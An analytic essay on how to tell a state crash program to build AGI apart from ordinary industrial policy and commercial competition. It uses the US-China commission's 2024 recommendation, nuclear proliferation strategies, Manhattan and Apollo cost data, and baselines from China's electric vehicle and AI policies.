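# Telling a crash AGI program apart from ordinary industrial policy and commercial competition

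## The question and why it is hard to answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though sources differ on the exact threshold. Several companies say they are trying to build it. Whether a government is also trying, and how hard, is a separate question. Other governments have reason to care about the answer, because they may start a race of their own if they believe a rival is racing towards AGI, and may be unprepared if they wrongly believe nobody is.

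The most intense kind of effort is a crash program, in which a state tries to reach one technical goal in the shortest time and accepts costs and sacrifices that would be unacceptable in business or ordinary economic policy. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which The Washington Times (2024) described as a secret "crash project" to develop the first nuclear bomb. China's own bomb project, Project 596, succeeded in 1964.

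A crash AGI program can look from the outside like industrial policy or commercial competition, which are both much more common, because all three involve building data centers, buying chips and hiring researchers. Industrial policy is state support for a sector through money, land, power, procurement or rules, meant to raise growth, capacity or self-reliance. Commercial competition is companies spending and building to win customers, investors and talent, whether or not they also say they are pursuing AGI.

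Analysts who cannot read a government's secret orders watch for indicators, which are observable events or conditions that they expect to see if a hypothesis is true. But an indicator can also appear when the hypothesis is false. A doctor who suspects malaria learns very little from a fever, for example, because influenza or an infected tooth can also cause one. The doctor learns much more from finding the malaria parasite in the patient's blood, because influenza and tooth infections do not cause that.

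The baseline of an indicator is how often it appears when there is no crash program. The diagnosticity of a piece of evidence is how strongly it favors one hypothesis over another, not just whether it fits one of them. Analysts can quantify diagnosticity by comparing how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Like fever as a sign of a particular disease, most of the evidence people cite when they say that a country is racing to build AGI has a high baseline and low diagnosticity.

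### How the question became practical

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a 12-member panel that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress*, which it sent to Congress on November 19, 2024. The commissioners singled out ten of the report's 32 recommendations as the most important. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI.

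They named two measures. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would also give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which marks national priority in the system that ranks defense orders. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, explained in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the government could not seize private property, but it would be first in line for chips, data center capacity and even electrical transformers. Making other buyers wait is a fair description of what sets a crash program apart from a subsidy.

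The commissioners did not write that China had such a program, but one of them came close to saying so in an interview. Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Anna Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*).

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) presents the commission's evidence on Chinese AI. It describes a 2017 national plan to make China a leader in AI by 2030, state-led investment in semiconductors of more than $150 billion since 2014 by one estimate, and a government target to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities had opened more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programs since 2018, and China's share of the top 2 percent of AI researchers had risen from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12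 percent in 2022. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to relate directly to AI, most often to autonomous vehicles.

The commission did not connect any of this to AGI in its AI section, and the term occurs only in the recommendation. Some of what the commission reported would be surprising in a crash program. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, complained that there were "too many" and that they wasted computing power. Regulators were making companies test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions to show that the answers were politically "safe". We might expect a government rushing to build AGI to merge some of the teams and waive some of the tests. A secret project could still have existed alongside these companies, but the commission offered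 no evidence of one.

Critics noticed the gap at once. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all of them where the commissioners recommend that the United States race to build it. Lovely asked why, if there was solid evidence for Helberg's claim, the report did not include it. Lovely also noted that the 2017 plan set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely converted to about $190 billion. When Lovely wrote, a market forecaster was already projecting $155 billion for China in 2030, so the target looked to Lovely like an ordinary growth goal.

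The argument from the 2017 plan is the weaker of the two. The plan predates ChatGPT by five years, and the government could have changed its mind privately since then without announcing it. Lovely conceded that official statements should be read with some skepticism, and he did not claim that China was not racing.

The argument from silence is better, but it also has limits. A commission that wants Congress to fund a Manhattan Project has a strong reason to print its best evidence of a rival one, so the absence of such evidence is some evidence that no rival project exists. But the commissioners also received classified briefings, and they put some of what they learn in a classified annex. AI is not among the briefing topics they named, which include Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's overhead surveillance, but they gave those only as examples.

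Ball objected more to the reasoning than to the sources. To Ball, the recommendation read like an insertion, perhaps a trial balloon, that nothing else in the document justified. Many of the military uses that the commissioners cited, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, are unlikely to depend on large general-purpose models. If so, the 119 contracts are weak evidence about AGI, whatever they show about the Chinese military. Ball also quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought that China could put up a gigawatt data center in six months and fill it with a million chips, and who added, "They just haven't had that centralization effort yet." Patel was talking about who would win a race, but the remark also describes something that a crash program would probably produce and that scattered commercial buying would not.

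Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to the other commissioners, defended it to Axios early in 2025 by saying that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce it. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about complacency. In May, Kuiken said of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). He told people who feared setting off an arms race that one was basically under way already.

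This argument has some force as a case for precaution, because intelligence agencies do miss things, and someone who thinks a miss would be a catastrophe can reasonably prepare on thin evidence. But it doesn't support the claim that China is racing. Kuiken wanted Americans to hold the assumption "at all times", so nothing an analyst sees could count against it. Analysts would take a strong Chinese model as confirmation and a weak one as a sign that China was hiding a better one. Lovely recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

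### Signs that rise in every favored sector

Even if the commission had argued its case more carefully, a deeper difficulty would remain. Budgets, construction, chip purchases, recruitment and leaders' speeches all increase in any sector that a government favors. The commission's own chapter shows this, because it covers AI alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, and the same signs appear in each.

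| Sign | In AI and chips | In another favored sector |
|---|---|---|
| National plan | 2017 plan to lead in AI by 2030 | Five-year plans and "Made in China 2025" give priority to electric vehicles |
| State money | More than $150 billion for semiconductors since 2014 | At least $230.9 billion for electric vehicles and batteries, 2009–2023 |
| Construction | A network of data centers in the western provinces | Battery plants: six producers based in China held 77 percent of world capacity in 2022 |
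| Purchases abroad | $42.5 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2023 | The seed company Syngenta, for $44 billion, in 2017 |
| Leaders' words | The premier announces an "AI+" initiative in 2024 | Xi Jinping tells the Central Committee in 2020 that quantum technology has "strategic value" |

Everyone accepts that China's support for car batteries, shown in the right-hand column, is industrial policy and not a Manhattan Project. The money is of the same order as for AI and the plans are as prominent, so the left-hand column alone cannot show that AI is different.

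Budget size also misleads in the other direction. Kuiken put the cost of the American AGI program at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. In May 2024 a single Chinese state-backed semiconductor fund raised $47.5 billion. If Kuiken's estimate is roughly right, a crash program could cost less than one round of ordinary industrial policy funding, and an analyst looking for the largest budget would miss it.

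Companies produce the same signs without state backing. In 2024, the USCC noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta were building computing capacity with tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The United States had no AGI program at the time, and the commission was asking for one. In China, state and commercial spending are hard to separate even on paper. By June 2024, the central government had put about $6.2 billion into the western data centers, and other investors had put in more than $28.4 billion. Those other investors include both state-owned telecom operators and private companies such as Alibaba.

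Urgent language is also a poor guide. A year after the AGI recommendation, the same commission called on Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" national goal by 2030, as described in The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Commission on China Calls for 'Quantum First' National Goal by 2030* (2025). Both were only recommendations from an advisory panel, but a Chinese analyst reading the two reports side by side could conclude that Washington was about to launch two crash programs.

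### Wanting AGI, racing for it and being close

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether a state wants AGI, whether it has a crash program to get it, and whether it is close to success. Kuiken's remark to Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" is about wanting AGI. Helberg's word "racing" is about having a program. Kuiken's assumption that China is not showing its best is about how close China has come. The answer to any one of these questions could be yes while the answers to the others are no, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

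In November 2024 the United States had no crash program, though it was about as close to AGI as any country, since its companies led the world in AI models by the commission's own account. Conversely, a state's leaders could order an all-out effort even though its engineers cannot get the chips. The commission cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. That gap affects how soon a Chinese program could succeed, but it is little evidence about whether one exists. A government can also want AGI and say so in public, but leave the work to companies because it thinks they will do it better or because it would rather spend the money on something else.

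The same separation helps in interpreting surprises. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Axios asked the commissioners whether it had increased their sense of urgency. The model was good evidence about how close China was but provided little evidence about a state program, since a capable company that wanted customers and prestige would have done the same without one.

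Several later assessments disagree with Helberg about whether China has a crash AGI program. The Wire China published an argument that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines. By March 2026, the commission's own research working group had described a Chinese strategy that combines deployment in industry with open models, which anyone can download and run (USCC, *Two Loops*, 2026). These assessments must also pass the test that the commission's evidence failed, which is whether the evidence would look any different if the opposite conclusion were true.

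Applying that test takes several steps, and their order matters. The analyst first writes hypotheses that predict different things, because "China is racing" and "China is backing its AI industry", as usually stated, predict nearly all the same things. The analyst then finds out how often each sign appears where there is no crash program, uses that to measure how well the sign separates the hypotheses, and sorts a published list of warning signs by that measure. Next, the analyst checks the assumptions behind the reading, including Kuiken's curtain, and then weighs the hypotheses against each other. The analyst can then work through the evidence on China, choose what to look for next, state a level of confidence, and judge how much the evidence and methods can support.

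## Writing hypotheses that predict different things

"Yes" and "no" are both broad answers to the question of whether a country has a crash AGI program, because each covers situations that look very different from outside. "Yes" could mean a secret project, which would produce silence, or a public campaign, which would produce speeches and budget lines. An analyst who doesn't separate the two can count both silence and speeches as evidence of a program. "No" could mean that the government wants every factory to use AI, that it is leaving AGI to the country's companies, or that it is getting ready to start a program later. A rival should respond differently to each of these, even though none of them is a crash program today.

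Scholars of nuclear weapons ran into a similar problem. According to *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), a review of a book by the political scientist Vipin Narang, they had struggled for more than a decade to measure how close a state was to a bomb. Narang got further by asking how states pursue one. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) lists four strategies: hedging, sprinting, hiding, and "sheltered pursuit", in which a great power protects the state while it builds. Narang's later book splits hedging into three types. The strategies exclude one another, so evidence for one counts against the rest.

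The six hypotheses below do the same job for AGI.

| Hypothesis | Who decides | Goal | Urgency | What gives way | Concentration | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Secret state crash program | A few top leaders | AGI before any rival | Extreme | Other users of chips and power; freedom to publish | One chain of command, perhaps many sites | The program's existence, budget and staff |
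| B. Open national mobilization | The government, in public | AGI as a declared national goal | Very high, usually with a deadline | Other public spending; other buyers' orders | One lead agency, many contractors | Technical details |
| C. Industrial policy to spread AI | Ministries and local governments | Growth through wide use of AI | Moderate, on multiyear plans | Public money, some of it wasted | Low | Little |
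| D. Companies pursuing AGI, with state tolerance and ordinary support | Executives and investors | AGI, revenue and market share | High while the money lasts | Investors' short-term profits | Several rival companies | Trade secrets |
| E. Hedging | National leaders and planners | The ability to start quickly | Low until a trigger | Some efficiency | Scattered, but easy to combine | Contingency plans and the trigger |
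| F. Program for show or deception | Officials who want an audience to believe in it | A rival's fear or the public's approval | High in words only | Almost nothing | On paper only | How little lies behind it |

### What each hypothesis predicts

If A is true, the country should make or import more advanced chips than its known users can account for, and leading researchers should leave their jobs and stop publishing without reappearing elsewhere. In its history of the Manhattan Project, the Department of Energy (2010) describes subterfuge in obtaining labor and supplies, and an early ban on further articles about uranium. Companies also keep secrets, but they rarely hide who works for them.

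B predicts a published order that moves chips, power or staff from other users to a named AGI project. Chinese officials would call this a whole-nation system. Chessen and Martell (2025) draw much the same line between A and B in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, when they contrast the Manhattan Project, which was military, classified and had a single use, with the Apollo program, which was public and civilian. They want the United States to copy Apollo.

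Narang's work on nuclear proliferation suggests when a state would choose secrecy. NDU Press (2024) describes sprinting as an open dash, available to states that outsiders cannot threaten. States that fear an attack or economic pressure hide their programs instead. The Manhattan Project fits this imperfectly, because it was secret and Narang still counts the United States as a sprinter. But the reasoning also applies to AI, where a government that expects rivals to cut off its chips or sabotage its data centers has more reason to hide a crash program than to run it openly.

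C and D both involve a lot of visible building, so the best way to tell them apart is to see what happens when chips or money run short. If C is true, we would expect the state to favor hospitals, factories and small firms over the largest training runs when chips are scarce. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives an account that fits C, describing Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. If D is true, we would expect AGI work to shrink when investors pull back, and the state to let that happen. Under A or B, the state would step in with money because it wants AGI itself and not just a healthy industry.

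F predicts an announcement, but a year or two later the chips, electricity and researchers are still where the market would have put them. Wanting to impress people is not enough to make a program F. In April 1961 President Kennedy asked for a space program with "dramatic results in which we could win", as The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* recounts. Apollo was partly for show, but the United States then paid for it in full. If a state instead claims to be doing C while it does A, the program belongs under A.

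### Why hedging needs its own hypothesis

Levite identified nuclear hedging as a national strategy between pursuing a bomb and giving one up. Narang argues that scholars neglected hedging because they study the states that got the bomb. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he says hedgers "put the pieces in place to exercise the option quickly", and he counts Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran among them.

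His three kinds of hedging differ in what the state is waiting for. A technical hedger faces no acute threat and keeps the technology for a bomb within reach. An insurance hedger has a great power's protection and would build a bomb if it lost that protection. Japan is the standard example. Whenever its security worsens, its leaders hint that they might build a bomb, and the United States renews its promises to protect Japan. A hard hedger faces a threat alone but lacks domestic agreement to build a bomb.

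An AGI version of E should therefore include a specific trigger, such as a rival starting a program or a loss of access to foreign chips. Otherwise E can explain anything, because a state could one day redirect the capacity of any data center. This problem is worse for AI than for nuclear technology. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure in a narrow niche, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical.

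So E's distinctive prediction has to be spending that makes no sense for present users. The state would build the ability to switch, for example by funding high-capacity links that the data centers' customers don't need, securing legal powers to take the sites over, or rehearsing a takeover. It would then leave those arrangements unused.

### How large and how fast a crash program is

The Manhattan and Apollo programs help quantify what "crash" means. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compared them in 2009 with the energy research the US government funded after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

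| Measure | Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | Apollo, 1960–1973 | Energy research at its height, 1975–1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration in fiscal years | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $40 billion |
| Average cost per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

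The energy column is the useful one for an analyst. Energy research would have counted as a crash program by its spending and rhetoric, since it cost as much per year as Apollo and more in total than the Manhattan Project, and President Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war". But its share of GDP was only a quarter of Apollo's or the Manhattan Project's, and it had several goals that sometimes conflicted.

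The table is based on a cost of $19.4 billion for Apollo. The Planetary Society puts the cost at $25.8 billion in the money of the time, including $5.2 billion for facilities, salaries and overhead. NASA as a whole took 5.3 percent of the federal budget in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, so anyone who wants a program "the size of Apollo" should say whether they mean Apollo or NASA. The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, but monthly figures from an official history show that the peak was in 1944. A reader posted those figures under Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*

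By those monthly figures, the project's spending rose from $16 million in 1942 to $345 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944. Late in 1942 the bomb was mostly an idea on paper, and 22 months later the project had 125,310 workers. Workers at the big sites left so often that the total over the whole war was much higher. Wellerstein estimates it at about 485,000 people, or one American in 250. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had at most a couple of thousand of them, so an outsider who counted only physicists would have badly underestimated the project's size. Apollo grew more slowly. Its contractors had 36,500 employees on the program in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965.

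Programs with similar goals can move at very different speeds. Apollo was a crash program and NASA's current Artemis program is not, although both have much the same stated goal of putting people on the Moon. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) estimates that Artemis will spend about $105 billion by its first landing, whereas Apollo spent about $290 billion in the same dollars.

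The sacrifices are clearest in how the Manhattan Project handled uncertainty. In May 1942 its scientists had four ways to make bomb material and could not tell which was best, so they recommended pushing all four towards production at once. In November the leaders dropped one, the centrifuge, and sent the other three straight to full-scale plants without pilot plants. The chemical company DuPont warned that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. On December 1, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told DuPont to start design and construction anyway. The first self-sustaining chain reaction, on which the whole plutonium route depended, took place the next day. The project ended up spending roughly 15 times its original estimate of about $148 million.

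### What carries over to AI

A spending threshold doesn't work equally well in every country. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put 0.4 percent of US GDP at about $122 billion a year, and the 0.8 percent that NASA received at its peak at about $244 billion. They also projected that American companies would spend around $230 billion a year on AI hardware without any national project. A threshold based on GDP would therefore be met in the United States whether or not there was a crash program. The same threshold would still be useful in a country whose companies spend much less.

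The workforce measure is not much better, because most of the money goes to chips. A program also doesn't need a remote site like Los Alamos, since a state can spread computing across many places. People disagree about what would count as AGI, whereas success was easy to recognize for the bomb and the Moon landing. The Congressional Research Service also stresses that the government was the only customer for the bomb and Apollo. AI has millions of paying customers, so a state can get a great deal of AI without ordering it.

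Priority and waste carry over to AGI much better. An AGI crash program would probably take chips from paying customers, fund several technical routes before knowing which works, and accept losses that would ruin a company. Parallel routes count as evidence only if one sponsor pays for them, because rival companies also try different routes without a shared plan.

Pooling is the most measurable of these features. Berg and Ho treat the consolidation of private computing power as one of three defining features of an AI Manhattan Project, along with government initiative and spending on the historical scale. They estimate that pooling alone would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute and bring progress in scaling forward by about a year. A reasonable test for A or B is whether one state-directed project controls more than half of the country's advanced AI compute,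 though the exact fraction is a judgment call. Neither subsidies nor competition would normally produce this result, because most companies would have to give up their own models.

### When a sprint makes sense

Even a government that badly wants AGI may have no use for a crash program yet. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argue that a huge effort is worthwhile only once the main theoretical breakthroughs are in place and the remaining work is mostly engineering, a period they call the runway. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide the problem into parts. By 1942 scientists could list the parts, and more money could speed up work on many of them at once. Levin and Maas call this divisibility the problem's "surface area".

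They suggest six signs that the runway has come into view:

- Researchers can name sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
- They can estimate how much performance improves with more data, compute and training time.
- Progress depends more on capital than on rare insights.
- Teams can try several approaches in parallel.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Well-informed labs and governments start to behave as if they had seen the runway.

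In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached the point where a crash program could build AGI. Almost no leading lab claimed to have an engineering plan for AGI, and none had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year. They also expected that a secret American or Chinese project would have started persistent rumors, and they knew of no credible ones.

The funding argument no longer holds, since the leading AI companies now spend far more than that. The case that spending produces progress has become much stronger. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) concluded that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue to the end of the decade. Results have improved as these inputs have grown. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that OpenAI's o1 model solved 2 percent of a very hard set of mathematics problems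 and that its successor, o3, solved 25 percent months later. Models in late 2026 are far stronger than either.

The second and third signs suggest that AI is much closer to the runway than it was in 2020. The first is less clear, because there is no agreed list of parts that add up to AGI. Feedback can also be slow. Berg and Ho point out that a very large training run needs smaller trial runs first, which take time however much money is available. Company behavior is a weaker sign than it was in 2020, when a lab that raised billions would have been betting on AGI. Today it could simply be meeting demand for its products.

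If leaders believe that AI is on the runway, A and B become more likely because a sprint now looks like it might work. Levin and Maas expect each state to reason that if it can sprint, so can its rival, which pushes both to start early. D also becomes more likely, since companies can see the same opportunity. Levin and Maas defined a sprint, very roughly, as a project 10 to 100 times larger than existing ones and beyond the means of private companies. If Berg and Ho are right, even pooling all of America's AI compute would not reach 10 times. An analyst who waits for a project far larger than the private ones could therefore miss a real crash program.

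Leaders can also be wrong about the runway. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative. Levin and Maas regard the program as a premature attempt at what people now call AGI. The attempt was sincere, so it was not F.

### Mixtures, changes and dates

Countries will often fit more than one hypothesis. Brookings attributes the direction Chinese AI developers have taken to both the limits on their industry and Beijing's priorities, which is a mixture of D and C. The program Chessen and Martell propose for the United States is B with a good deal of C, since it would help small businesses adopt AI and build shared data for many industries. An analyst can allow for mixtures by asking which goal gets priority when both need the same chips.

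The hypothesis that fits a country can also change. C turns into B if a government that has been spreading compute across its economy starts pulling it back for one project. D can turn into A or B without the state buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the US Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. Read literally, the Act would let the government take up so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* adds that a state could sprint by secretly supporting private companies, in which case A would look like D from outside. The telltale sign would be a company that has more chips than it could have paid for and shows little interest in customers.

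*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* considers it plausible that larger investments will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that the state must therefore take over the labs. The state could instead buy what it needs from them, as it buys aircraft.

These changes rarely have a clear starting point. The Department of Energy's history concludes that no single decision created the American bomb project. The government began with $6,000 in February 1940, mainly for experiments with graphite and uranium. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and approved the full-scale plants that December. An analyst who called the effort modest support for university research would have been right in 1940 but badly wrong in 1943. Each hypothesis therefore needs a date when it is supposed to be true and a date by which its predicted evidence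 should have appeared.

A dated forecast is not much use without a test of whether it came true. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that "somewhere around 26/27" Washington would be asking whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He thought China would probably have launched a "formidable AGI effort" by then. Unlike most forecasts, this one has a date, but it has no test for "formidable". Someone who wants it to be right could count a large round of subsidies, while a reader hoping to prove it wrong could dismiss anything short of a new Los Alamos.

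B can be tested if it predicts that, by the end of 2027, the Chinese government will publish an order moving chips from commercial customers to a named AGI project. If no such order appears, B was wrong for that period. E can be tested only after its trigger occurs. If the state has converted none of the spare capacity a year later, C or D explains that capacity better.

Hypothesis A is the hardest to test, because its supporters can always attribute missing evidence to Kuiken's curtain of secrecy. The Manhattan Project's growth gives a rough limit on how long that explanation is plausible. A secret program that began in January 2025 and grew at the same pace would have reached full size by November 2026, and by then its demand for chips, power and people should have left gaps in the public record. An analyst who looks for those gaps with good data and doesn't find them should lower the probability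 of A rather than move the assumed start date to 2026.

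## Finding out how often the signs appear without a crash program

To find out how often a sign appears without a crash program, an analyst has to look for it in cases where almost everyone agrees there was none. The cases should also resemble the one in dispute. A doctor who wants to know how well fever indicates malaria checks how common fever is among people with other illnesses, not among healthy people. Chinese AI should likewise be compared with other sectors the government favors, not with the average Chinese industry.

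Three comparisons can supply cases without a crash program. China's other favored sectors show what the state does for any industry it wants to grow. AI programs in other countries show what governments do when AI is booming. China's earlier AI policy shows what its officials did before a sprint for AGI made sense.

### China's other favored sectors

Electric vehicles are the best-documented case. In *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that state support totaled $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023. He counts buyer rebates, a sales tax exemption, charging stations, research and government purchases. His *China's EV Sector* breaks this support down by year and type, which is more useful here than the total. Support rose almost 80 percent in one year, from $16.8 billion in 2020 to $30.1 billion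 in 2021. About three quarters of the increase came from the sales tax exemption, which costs the state more whenever people buy more electric cars. So spending can rise sharply in a single year without any new decision in Beijing.

By 2023 support had reached $45.3 billion, or about 0.25 percent of China's GDP, compared with 0.4 percent each for the Manhattan Project and Apollo at their peaks. But Kennedy's figure leaves out cheap land and credit, local government investments and subsidies to battery makers, which he thought might together be as large as what he counted. If so, China's support for electric cars was a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project at its peak.

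The other familiar signs were there too:

- **Local investment:** In 2020 the city of Hefei put 5 billion yuan into the carmaker NIO in exchange for 17 percent of its core business.
- **Duplicated projects:** China had about 200 producers of electric vehicles, few of them profitable, and in 2023 it used less than 40 percent of its capacity to make battery cells.
- **National champions:** Government subsidies to the battery maker CATL rose from $76.7 million in 2018 to $809.2 million in 2023.
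- **State buying:** Government departments accounted for more than 40 percent of electric vehicle sales between 2009 and 2017, according to The Wire China, and took almost all of the early models from BYD, now one of the largest producers.

The duplication matters because a crash program would also be wasteful. Kennedy blames the waste in electric vehicles on a system that spreads support too widely and continues it for too long.

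Solar power shows how quickly China can build without a crash program. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short comments by specialists, Jeremy Wallace notes that China added 88 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2022 and 216 in 2023. Its factories can now make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, about three times what the country installed in 2025.

Semiconductors are a less clean comparison. The state has spent heavily on them, and NewsDay's *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy* finds that cash subsidies, as a share of value added, are highest in priority sectors such as this one. But AI needs chips, so if there were a secret AGI program, some of the chip money might belong to it. Textiles don't have this problem, and *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) analyzes them with the same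 framework as electric cars and advanced chips. In that framework, officials give favored firms better access to state-controlled resources and help them find buyers and skilled workers. If a favored firm trained AI models, a foreign analyst might describe the help with hiring as a recruitment drive.

Official language is no more distinctive. Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in China's new five-year plan, up from six in the previous one. But Mei Danowski points out in the same collection that the plan also aims to make China a "superpower" in manufacturing, quality, aerospace, transportation and cyberspace. Commercial spaceflight went from one passing mention to a place among ten "new industries".

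Ordinary support is also large enough to hide a crash program. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Industrial Policy in China*, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate that support for favored sectors costs about 4 percent of GDP a year. A program that took the same share of the economy as Apollo did would cost a tenth of that. Officials could pay for it by moving money between sectors, without changing the total.

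### AI programs in other countries

South Korea has a large government AI program that no one calls a crash program. In November 2025 President Lee Jae-myung presented a budget with 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, about three times the 2025 amount. This is roughly 0.4 percent of South Korea's GDP, the same share that the United States spent on Apollo. The government had also chosen five teams to build national AI models, given them computing power, and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two were left. If China had announced the same contest, many people in Washington would have taken it as proof of a race to AGI. The usual explanation for South Korea's contest is that the country doesn't want to depend on American or Chinese models.

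Other governments have announced programs with some of the same features. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. India's cabinet approved about $1.25 billion in 2024 for a program that includes shared computing power and Indian models. The United Arab Emirates is planning a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Governments that want a place in the AI industry therefore commonly buy chips, fund national models and plan giant data centers.

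These sums are hard to compare directly, because some governments spend more on every industry. CSIS's *Red Ink* found that China spends over twice as much on industrial policy, as a share of GDP, as South Korea, the next highest in the study. If China devoted the same share of its industrial policy spending to AI as South Korea does, it would spend something like 0.8 percent of GDP on AI. This very rough estimate suggests that even a program with twice Apollo's share of the economy might not stand out in China.

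### Chinese AI policy since 2017

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) divide Chinese AI policy into four periods. They argue that the government favors growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong.

| Period | Leading agency | Policy | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Ministry of Science and Technology | A national plan, heavy investment and few rules | China's share of world equity funding for AI startups rises from 11% to 48% in one year |
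| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Fines, investigations and rules on algorithms | A $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba; state bodies take board seats in technology companies |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Cyberspace Administration and the economic planning agency | Softer rules to help companies after ChatGPT | Companies file 64 generative AI services with the regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024 |
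| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Unsettled | The "AI+" campaign, with signs of tighter control | Local governments rush to adopt DeepSeek's models; some of its staff reportedly give up their passports |

The Go-Go period is the best baseline for how often the signs appear without a crash program. Chinese leaders then thought of AI mainly as a set of specific tools, such as face recognition and factory automation, and Levin and Maas believed as late as 2020 that a crash program probably couldn't have built AGI. Yet an analyst in 2018 would have seen a national plan, heavy spending, and provinces competing to become AI hubs. Much of the state's role wasn't new. The government created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and in the 2017 plan it directed that existing system toward AI.

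The next two periods provide baselines for signs that have nothing to do with money. Between 2020 and 2022, the state tightened its control over companies developing AI. Singer and Sheehan attribute this to the Communist Party's worries about inequality and about losing control of information, though it might look like preparation for a takeover. After ChatGPT appeared, regulators dropped the harshest parts of their draft rules for generative AI. China's economy was growing at one of its slowest rates in decades at the time, and officials wanted companies to invest, though we might expect the same change from a government in a hurry to build AGI.

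The restrictions on DeepSeek's staff are more unusual. Officials in Zhejiang province have also reportedly screened its investors and told headhunters not to approach its employees. Singer and Sheehan describe nothing similar in the earlier periods, so this sign probably has a lower baseline than spending does. But the years after 2022 can't be used to set that baseline, because counting them as years without a crash program would assume the answer to the question in dispute.

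### How the United States would look from abroad

An analyst in Beijing who applied a typical list of warning signs to the United States in late 2026 would probably start with money. Brookings put the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for the year at $650 billion. By the end of October, the four companies' forecasts for capital spending had reached $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about six times the $122 billion a year that Berg and Ho calculated for a project taking the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in, which might look like a disregard for cost.

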